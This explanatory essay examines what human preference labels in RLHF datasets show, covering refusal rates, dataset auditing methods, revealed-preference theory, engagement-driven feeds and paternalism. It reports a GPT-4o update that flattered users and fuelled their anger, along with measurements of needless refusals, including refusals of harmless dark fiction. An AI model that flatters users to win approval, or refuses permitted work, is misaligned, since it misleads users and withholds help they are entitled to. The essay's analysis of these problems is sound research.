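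Preference labels do not cause every refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by a classifier, a separate program that stops a request before or during the answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusals, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Changing the model's preference labels would not remove the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

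The measured refusal rate also depends on the counting method. Across a broader set of prompts, some of them harmful, a program that looked for typical opening phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%. Judging the whole answers gave 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal and then answered anyway. For Opus 5, the program undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% compared with 11.5% for whole answers, because the model tended to refuse in a conversational tone.

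Partial answers are the hardest to classify. *RefusalBench* found that models partly complied 15.8% of the time. Counting those answers, and the 1.3% of cases with no usable response, as refusals raises the refusal rate from 30.2% to 47.3%. A biologist who needed the missing step would probably call a partial answer a refusal, while a designer who chose to withhold that step would call it a success.

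## Finding the values in a finished dataset

An outsider who downloads a preference dataset usually gets the prompts, answers and labels, but not the instructions used to produce them. They can check whether the labels favor refusals by counting how often refusals win, but this only finds preferences that someone thought to look for. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds preferences automatically and applied it to seven datasets.

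### From pairs of answers to readable features

The method starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Movva and colleagues compute one for each answer in a pair and subtract B's from A's. The result captures how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret its 1,536 numbers. The researchers therefore train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each difference from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit pushes the network to learn differences that recur across many pairs, such as one answer using emojis. A feature's value is positive if A shows it more and negative if B does.

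To name a feature, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with high values for that feature and asked what distinguished the answers. A smaller model then applied the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the description only if the smaller model's results correlated with the feature's values, which happened for about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset.

Designers can check which preferences their data could measure before they pay annotators, because the check doesn't use the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but generated the model answers differently. The answers in PRISM's pairs differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

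The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a regression:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature value + γ × difference in length)

Here σ is the same function as in Arena's style control, and β measures how well the feature predicts the label when the answers are equally long. β is then converted into a change in win rate, which is A's win rate when A shows the feature more minus A's win rate when B does. For refusing, this change is −31 percentage points in Arena. If the order of the answers makes no difference, a refusal therefore beats an equally long alternative about 34.5% of the time and loses 65.5% of the time.

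### How much of the labels the features explain

For five of the seven datasets, the researchers compared predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same labels. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column shows the features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

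| Dataset | Features | Reward model | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A short list of features explains nearly everything the reward model could learn from Arena, but misses most of what it could learn from Anthropic's data. One likely reason is that the features describe the answers without the prompt. Anthropic's two collections often rewarded opposite behaviour, so the same feature could help an answer in one and hurt it in the other. Combining information about the prompt and the answers raised the AUC of a related predictor on Anthropic's data from 0.647 to 0.674, though it made little difference on average.

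The list also depends on the auditor's settings. For Community Alignment, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number that were distinct and readable from 24 to 72. Across the datasets, the longer lists did not improve prediction.

Some designers' rules would be hard to find at any setting. DivPO favours answers the assistant rarely gives, and an auditor who sees only the two answers in each pair can't tell which one was rare.

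### Opposite preferences under the same name

The effects below are in percentage points and come from six of the datasets. Tulu is a mixture of preference data for the open model Tulu 3.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
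| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's voters went by their own preferences, while the people who labelled Anthropic's harmlessness data followed instructions. A developer who pools the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting labels about refusals. The datasets also conflict on style. Movva and colleagues had a language model look for the same features in several datasets, and found that answers that joked instead of giving advice were more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely to be preferred in Anthropic's data.

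PRISM's participants disliked both firm opinions and a refusal to take any position. These results are less contradictory than they look, because participants favoured neutral answers that still engaged with the subject.

Movva and colleagues checked their features against reasons that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. The reason matched at least one of the pair's four active features in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random. This is encouraging, but the reasons people give for a choice may not be why they made it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their choices.

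### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to repair Arena's data. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a small Llama reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its results on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change detectably.

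The same reversal changed Arena's rankings. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of battles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This repair adds a value judgment to data made of human votes. The voters had already shown which answer they wanted, so the new labels can't be defended as predictions of their choices. They can be defended only on the grounds that refusing is better for the user or protects someone else. The higher safety score doesn't establish either claim, because the test also depends on its makers' judgment of when an assistant should refuse.

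The published examples with the strongest refusal feature show how much this judgment covers, and several are requests for fiction. In one, a user wants an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it and won the vote, while the other declined because of "implied harmful acts". Swapping those labels teaches a reward model to prefer the refusal, although it is hard to say whom refusing this dark comedy protects. In another example, the losing model refused to write a script that dwelt on the body of a child character. That refusal is much easier to defend, but the method treats both the same way.

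Reversing a vote against a refusal also goes further than ignoring it, because the refusal then counts in the model's favour. Suppose models X and Y meet in 100 battles. X refuses in ten of them and loses all ten, and they split the other 90 evenly, so X's win rate is 45%. Deleting the ten battles would raise it to 50%, but reversing them raises it to 55%, a swing of about 70 Elo points from the original result.

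Movva and colleagues are open about the change and give a reason for it, though the standard dataset format has no column for either.

### Recovering written principles

A second method produces rules instead of numerical features. Constitutional AI uses written principles to make labels. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to infer principles from labels. A language model reads a pair and its label and proposes reasons for the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar proposals and keep one from each group. A model then applies each principle to the pairs, and the final list contains the principles that best match the labels.

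The researchers tested the method on data whose labelling rules they knew. In one set of 30 pairs, the labels favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The recovered principles often closely resembled the real ones, and a model using them reproduced the labels better than one without them. The method also worked to some extent when the rules went against the model's own training. After the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human judgments, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels without principles and 61% with the recovered ones.

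The results were less clear on real data, where some lists recovered from human judgments included a principle to prefer wordy or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed such a rule. Different lists can also fit the same labels equally well, so finding a principle doesn't show that anyone used it.

By default, the method drops principles that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. This keeps the list general, but it could hide a safety rule. In the Anthropic data that Movva and colleagues examined, the answers differed in their engagement with violent or illegal requests in only 9% of the pairs.

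Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Forty-three of their 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. Inverse Constitutional AI did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. In a regression that included both lists, eight of its ten features still helped to predict the labels, compared with four of the ten from Movva and colleagues' method. Auditors would benefit from using both methods, since one tends to find specific patterns and the other broad principles.

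### Intended and unintended features

Neither method distinguishes what designers meant to reward from what they rewarded by accident. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) started from that distinction in *SEAL*, examining Anthropic's 2022 data using two "target" features, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn unintentionally, such as eloquence and a positive tone. GPT-4 Turbo marked which features each text had. The researchers then measured how much each feature added to a reward model's scores, holding the other features constant.

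They did this for two versions of the reward model, one trained on other datasets and one trained on those datasets plus Anthropic's. Being harmless lowered a text's score by 0.85 points in the first version but raised it by 2.09 in the second, while the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This is good evidence that Anthropic's labels taught the model to reward harmlessness, because the first version shows what the model rewarded without them.

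The trained model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. Some of those labels may be questionable. Where both versions of the reward model contradicted the human label and GPT-4 Turbo rated one answer better, that rating matched the human label only 34% of the time. This doesn't make the human labels wrong, since the models may share a standard of helpfulness that differs from the annotators'.

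Revel and colleagues also rewrote some of the texts to change their tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, and changes in how positive a text sounded accounted for some of the new errors. Rewriting gives stronger evidence than correlation because it changes the feature directly, but here it tested the reward model, not the annotators.

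Sorting features into targets and spoilers also requires judgment. The ability to refuse was not one of the two targets, although Anthropic's instructions called for some refusals. An auditor who knows only a dataset's stated aims may therefore mistake a deliberate choice for an accident.

### Why a penalty need not be a value

The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators' dislike of answers that changed the subject. Someone who wanted stylish outfits for a formal event got a lecture on renting clothes, and a beginner building a website got advice on hosting companies that use renewable energy. Movva and colleagues doubt that the penalty reflects public opinion on sustainability, partly because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

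The designers helped create this pattern by asking a model for answers with diverse values, which brought sustainability into conversations about other topics. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, because it learns from whatever predicts the label, whether or not that caused the choice.

Irrelevance may not fully explain the penalty. Its size varied with annotators' politics and country, which suggests that values played some part. Movva and colleagues also estimated how much individual annotators differed in their preference for answers that emphasised sustainability. If those differences follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about one annotator in ten favoured such answers. Comparing answers to prompts where sustainability is clearly relevant, such as a question about reducing a household's energy use,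 would help separate the effect of irrelevance from that of values.

### Separating an instruction from a taste

Values are harder to identify when annotators had guidelines. If annotators consistently marked answers with drug doses as worse, the labels alone can't show whether they disliked such answers or followed a rule against them. That information existed during labelling, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators don't usually record which guideline they relied on for each item.

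The way to find out is to have people label the same pairs under different instructions. Researchers would recruit annotators from one pool and assign them at random to two groups. One group would choose the answer they would want for themselves, and the other would follow the designers' guidelines. A single regression could then separate the two influences:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature value + δ × group × feature value + γ × difference in length)

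The group variable is 0 for people choosing for themselves and 1 for people following the guidelines, so β measures taste and δ measures what the guidelines add. In an invented example, answers without doses win 45% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, so the guidelines account for 35 percentage points. If the figures were 78% and 80%, the guidelines would mostly have matched what people already wanted. A dataset collected only under the guidelines would show 80% in both cases.

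The researchers should compare the groups' averages rather than count how many individual labels change, because people change their minds even without new instructions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. That figure comes from just 75 comparisons, but it suggests that counting changed labels could greatly exaggerate a guideline's effect. Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. In the data examined in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, it reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

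Researchers have run parts of this test. In a hate speech experiment, Röttger and colleagues varied the instructions for labelling the same posts, but they used single posts instead of pairs and measured agreement among annotators, which doesn't show which way a guideline moved the labels.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of routes in a simple driving game. A route lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Everyone learned these values, so they all had the same aim. Some then learned to judge a route by its points, and others by how good the decisions along it were. These standards can favour different routes, because a vehicle may pick up a coin while driving away from the goal.

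With ten people in each group judging the same pairs, training moved the labels significantly towards whichever standard the researchers had taught. Changing only the question on the screen also moved the labels in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only in some settings. When trained people moved to a new game, they kept applying the points standard but not the one based on decisions, perhaps because it was more tiring to use.

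The experiment shows that instructions can change labels while people's aims stay the same. It can't show how large the effect would be for chatbot answers, where annotators have their own aims that nobody knows in advance.

PKU-SafeRLHF comes closer to separating the effect of instructions from annotators' own taste, because it labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Where the two labels differ, they show how a change of instruction can change which answer is chosen. Neither label records which answer the annotator personally preferred, so the data still don't measure taste. Movva and colleagues analysed a version that combines the two judgments into one label per pair, so the two instructions can't be compared in it.

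## Whether choices show what people want

Even if annotators chose only for themselves, without guidelines, and nobody corrected their labels, the dataset might not show what they wanted. Economists and philosophers have argued about the gap between what people choose and what they want since long before chatbots existed.

Observers infer revealed preferences from people's choices, whereas stated preferences are those people report when asked. Votes on chatbot answers resemble both. A visitor to Arena chooses between two answers, but a paid annotator asked which one is better is doing something close to filling in a survey.

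### Preference as consistent choice

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers based on what they bought at given prices, with no claims about the satisfaction they felt. It relied on a consistency condition that economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that someone who chooses x when they could have had y never chooses y when they could have had x.

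Suppose the traveller from the earlier example chooses answer B, with the earplugs, over answer A, with the sedative. Later the traveller sees both answers again, along with answer C, about choosing a seat. Choosing B or C satisfies the condition, but choosing A violates it because B is still available.

Votes between two answers rarely test this condition, because datasets seldom show one person the same two answers twice. Someone could choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without violating it, since each pair comes up only once. Economists later added a stronger condition to rule out such cycles. Given these three votes, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three answers the same score, as if the voter liked them equally.

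The best defence of relying on choices is that, unlike wishes, they can be observed. They are also harder to fake than stated preferences, since someone pretending to love opera would have to buy a ticket. And relying on choices avoids having to judge other people's goals. A libertarian character makes this last point in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018), a fictional dialogue between technology executives. He argues that if people keep watching cat videos, the algorithm is working correctly, and that nobody in the room is entitled to decide that they should read poetry.

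The argument that choices show what people want because the chooser bears the consequences is much weaker for votes on answers. An Arena voter doesn't pay for the chosen answer or have to follow its advice, such as taking a sedative, and can vote for an answer they would never use without losing anything.

### Beliefs, commitments and the options on offer

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a choice alone can't reveal a preference. Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, not because he would rather die than live with her. Similarly, one traveller may vote for the sedative because they wrongly believe it is safe with wine, while another who wants the same things but knows the risk votes for the earplugs. The dataset would record opposite labels for people with the same preferences.

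The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when something else would leave them better off. An Arena voter might want the dose but vote for the refusal because they think an assistant shouldn't hand out doses to everyone. Hausman would still call this a preference, since he uses the word for a ranking that covers everything that matters to the person, including duty. On either view, the vote doesn't show which answer would have served the voter best.

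Sen also showed that a reasonable person can violate Samuelson's condition. A polite guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The guest could choose an apple or nothing both times, yet adding a second apple reverses the choice. A defender of the condition can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two. That removes the inconsistency, but only someone who knows that the guest cares about manners would think to describe the options that way.

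Johanna Thoma builds on this kind of reply in "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021). She accepts that economists need to know something about people's minds to describe the options as the choosers understood them. Once economists have described the options that way, she argues, they can still treat preferences as patterns in choice. The first traveller chose what looked like a safe sleeping pill, not a sedative that is dangerous with wine.

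Thoma's reply to Hausman's objection is a good one as far as economic method goes, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of preference datasets. They record the text of each answer but usually not how the voter understood it. Thoma is also defending a way of describing and predicting choices, which doesn't imply that people choose what is good for them.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

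People can also choose against their own considered wishes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Refilling the bowl may give the guest what they want, or it may make things worse if they hoped the bowl would go away.

Their model applies this to a feed of posts or videos. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the item hooked the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average, and after that, items are worth nothing to it. Every item also uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. This gives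 two formulas:

Welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

Session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wanted. The second covers the part after the reflective self has lost interest, when the user stays only because the impulsive self keeps being drawn in. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app.

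The table applies the formulas to some invented feeds, with W set to 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Average session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 6 items | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Harder to put down, but better | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.9 | 6 items | 3.5 |
| Very hard to put down | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
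| Harder still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.5 | The user quits | 0 |

Three of these feeds produce sessions of six items, but user welfare ranges from 1.5 to 3.5. A platform that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making the starting feed harder to put down, sessions would get longer until the user suddenly left, and just before that point the user would be getting no benefit from the feed. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make users happy, because it misreads what they do.

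The model shows that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones, a perspective Kleinberg and colleagues adopt openly. In the dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, the libertarian asks who is entitled to decide which desire should prevail. One colleague suggests measuring regret, but another points out that people might have regretted the alternative even more.

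In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so that decision is better evidence of what people want than the time they spend there. Real people also open apps out of habit, so even regular visits are imperfect evidence.

### Twitter feeds ranked by what users said they wanted

If engagement can mislead, a platform could ask people what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two approaches in an audit of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

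Compared with the latest tweets, the tweets picked for engagement were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to their authors' political opponents (0.24). Engagement was a poor guide to which political tweets users wanted, since they said they preferred the latest ones (by 0.18). Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred the ones picked for engagement (by 0.06).

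The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored each of a user's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than Twitter's.

The feed ranked by stated preference was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between this feed and Twitter's in how the tweets made readers feel about either side. They warn that ranking by stated preference might reinforce what people already believe.

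The researchers also tried breaking ties, where users had expressed no preference between tweets, in favour of tweets without political hostility. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing readers more of their own side. But the improvement came from a normative prior that the researchers added, even though it applied only to ties.

These results have limits. Nobody used the third feed, and about half the tweets available for it had already been picked for engagement. With millions of tweets to draw on, a platform might find civil posts from the other side that readers would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

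Asking people in general terms what they want from an assistant raises a different problem, because they can give the same answer and mean different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants said they would give an AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Many also distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request, which a vote between two answers cannot express. The instructions averaged only 40 words, so they probably reflect what came to mind first.

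### Ratings that rewarded flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse because they "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". OpenAI did not report training the model without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed.

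Users in a small trial also seemed to like the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. It later called that decision "the wrong call".

The episode is good evidence that a model can win immediate approval while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful, but weaker evidence that users would have rejected the flattery on reflection. OpenAI says the model failed to meet the company's own standard. It mentions user feedback among the signals it monitored after the release, but it published no figures comparing early ratings with later ones.

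In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. It also decided to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials looked good. By August, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

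OpenAI went further with GPT-5, released that month, by scoring answers for flattery and using the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, flattery became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

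If OpenAI trained on how satisfied users say they are months later, users could still prove it wrong about flattery, but they can't do that through a penalty based on OpenAI's own flattery score. The reported figures show that the penalty reduced flattery as OpenAI defines it, but not that users were better off. OpenAI may well be right about flattery, but it would need other evidence to show that.

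### Unstable ratings

Even one person's immediate reaction can vary. One PRISM participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings express no preference at all, drawing on research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to survey questions on which they have no opinion.

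The researchers classified 44 cases in which a participant scored identical answers from the same model at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to preferences that people made up on the spot. Four seemed to be mistakes, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

This classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They counted the greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no plausible reason to give the same greeting such different scores. But PRISM's opening round showed up to four answers together, so a participant might score a plain greeting low beside a warmer one and high beside a strange one. Both scores would then still express a preference, though they would depend on the other options, as the guest's choice did in Sen's example.

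They found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100.

The 18.6% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because "the most inconsistent" meant everyone above the median, or about half the annotators. The verdicts also came from simulated panels of five people, and a panel that small can easily change its majority on a close question. The dataset has many close questions because its designers drew 64% of the prompts from the middle of their scale of harm. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they reached 18.6%,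 but the two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

The measure of inconsistency is also doubtful. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Suppose two people's ratings vary equally overall. One rates three prompts about self-harm 90, 90 and 90, and the other rates them 10, 50 and 90. The second person counts as more inconsistent, but may have noticed that one prompt asked how to keep a friend safe and another asked for a method.

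This could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the other half would therefore make a safety dataset stricter, just as an entrance test can remove people who disagree with the designers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

Their comparison of reworded prompts tests stability more directly. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of the annotators' ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request. Only the first mentioned ignoring alarms, but that hardly explains a gap of 100 points.

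On balance, the evidence suggests that ratings are noisy measures of people's opinions more than that people generally lack opinions. Most annotators' ratings varied less within a theme than they would within random groups. Li and colleagues found that features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, and that models adapted to the individual predicted people's ratings better. Meaningless ratings would not follow the content of the prompts like this. However, some of the gain from adapting to individuals could come from rating habits, such as always using the top of the scale.

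Some individual ratings may still reflect no preference. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out. If someone picks answer A over answer B in 75 of 100 repeated comparisons, they probably have a weak preference for A, and averaging will reveal it. If they pick A about half the time, researchers can't tell from more votes whether they are indifferent, torn or without an opinion. Harm ratings record what people think is dangerous, so the 18.6% is weak evidence of what users want from an assistant.

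### What a vote between two answers can establish

One vote shows that one person, reading two answers at one moment, marked one as better. Many votes can support a forecast of how similar people would vote on similar answers, and developers can check that forecast against votes they kept out of training. The forecast can be accurate even if the voters were misinformed, acting from duty or swayed by flattery, because the next group of voters will probably be influenced in the same ways.

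To treat a vote as evidence of what someone wants, a designer must assume that the voter understood both answers, chose for themselves and would stand by the choice later. Even then, the vote shows only which of the two they preferred, and they may have wanted an answer that wasn't offered. A programmer who runs two programs and votes for the one that works nearly meets these conditions, but a traveller who votes for an answer recommending a sedative before a flight, without checking whether it is safe with wine, is far from meeting them.

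Asking the traveller again after the flight would give better evidence, though the answer would still depend on how the trip went and how the question was worded.

None of this shows that a designer's rule is a better guide to what people want. Lyngs and colleagues describe "Do What I Mean", a 1960s computing project in which Warren Teitelman tried to make programs correct users' commands to match what the users intended. Critics complained that the programs followed Teitelman's intentions instead.

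A designer who replaces votes with a rule needs to test both against the same standard. Suppose 100 travellers vote before a flight and report afterwards which answer they wish they had followed. If the votes match 60 of those reports, they are a poor guide, but a rule that always prefers the answer recommending earplugs would be worse if it matched only 45. If the rule matched 80, it would better predict what travellers want in hindsight. The designer would still need a reason to put that hindsight preference ahead of what travellers chose at the time, which raises the question of paternalism.

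## When designers may overrule what users choose

Even if a rule favouring the earplugs answer matches what most travellers say after their flights, a designer who builds it into the labels still gives travellers something other than what they chose at the time, for their own good. Critics would call that paternalism. Some kinds of paternalism are much easier to defend than others, and some rules that people call paternalistic are not.

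### What makes a rule paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin gives a standard definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Under it, one person acts paternalistically towards another if the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests, values or good.

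A designer who reverses a vote for the sedative clearly acts without consent, since neither the voter nor the later user knows about it. It is less clear that the designer interferes with anyone's liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. An AI company doesn't owe anyone a particular answer either, and a traveller can still read the leaflet in the packet. The company comes closer to interfering if it lets the traveller believe the assistant gave its best answer when it held something back.

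The word "only" in the definition also limits what counts as paternalism. A rule that protects a poisoner's victim is not paternalistic towards the poisoner, and a rule that saves the company money is not paternalistic towards anyone. Many rules are made for mixed reasons, and Dworkin leaves open how to classify a law that legislators passed for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough. A designer accused of paternalism can nearly always cite some other reason, so it helps to ask whether that reason would justify the rule by itself.

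Dworkin also distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. Someone who accepts only paternalism about means may stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believes he will float to the ground, since he is wrong about the facts, but must let him jump if he is doing it because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Similarly, a traveller who wants the sedative because they falsely believe it is safe with wine is mistaken about means, but one who knows the risk and cares more about sleeping is not.

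### The argument from unavoidable defaults

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, defend steering people as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. In their best-known example, the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make customers best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Few people would recommend the last two. Since the food has to go in some order, Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the one that is best for her customers, who can still take dessert instead of fruit.

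Defaults can have large effects. When one company began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan, while letting them opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Requiring every employee to decide also raises enrolment, though by less. Thaler and Sunstein point out that requiring a choice isn't neutral either, because many people would rather not have to choose.

An assistant also needs defaults. If a user asks for film suggestions and says nothing else, the answer must still have some length and some mix of genres, and the preference data will favour some lengths and mixes over others. But the need for defaults justifies a designer's choice only where the user has left something open. Someone who asks for ten more films like the last one has already settled the mix, so the designer can't claim that they had to choose one.

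Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalism" more broadly than Dworkin does, for any policy meant to improve people's lives by influencing their choices. Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would describe such policies just as well. In their later book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein added that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares this to a satellite navigation device, which picks the route after the driver picks the destination.

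One objection is that defaults work partly because people trust them. The economist David Friedman, in a post also called *Libertarian Paternalism*, argues that an employee who can't tell which option is better sensibly follows the default, assuming the employer chose it to fit what employees want. Once employees learn that someone set the default to steer them, they lose that reason to follow it.

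### Whether there is a true preference to consult

To guide people toward what they want, a designer must know what that is. Thaler and Sunstein describe poor choices as ones that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that this assumes a perfectly rational chooser inside each person, whose consistent preferences would emerge without psychological interference. They see no good evidence that such a chooser exists.

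In one experiment, students put a value on a coffee mug. Those who had been given the mug and could sell it back typically valued it at $7.12, while those choosing between the mug and money typically put it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

More intelligence might not reveal what a person truly prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. They then give him Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published. Joe now knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is in front, and he may have no true preference for the cafeteria director to serve.

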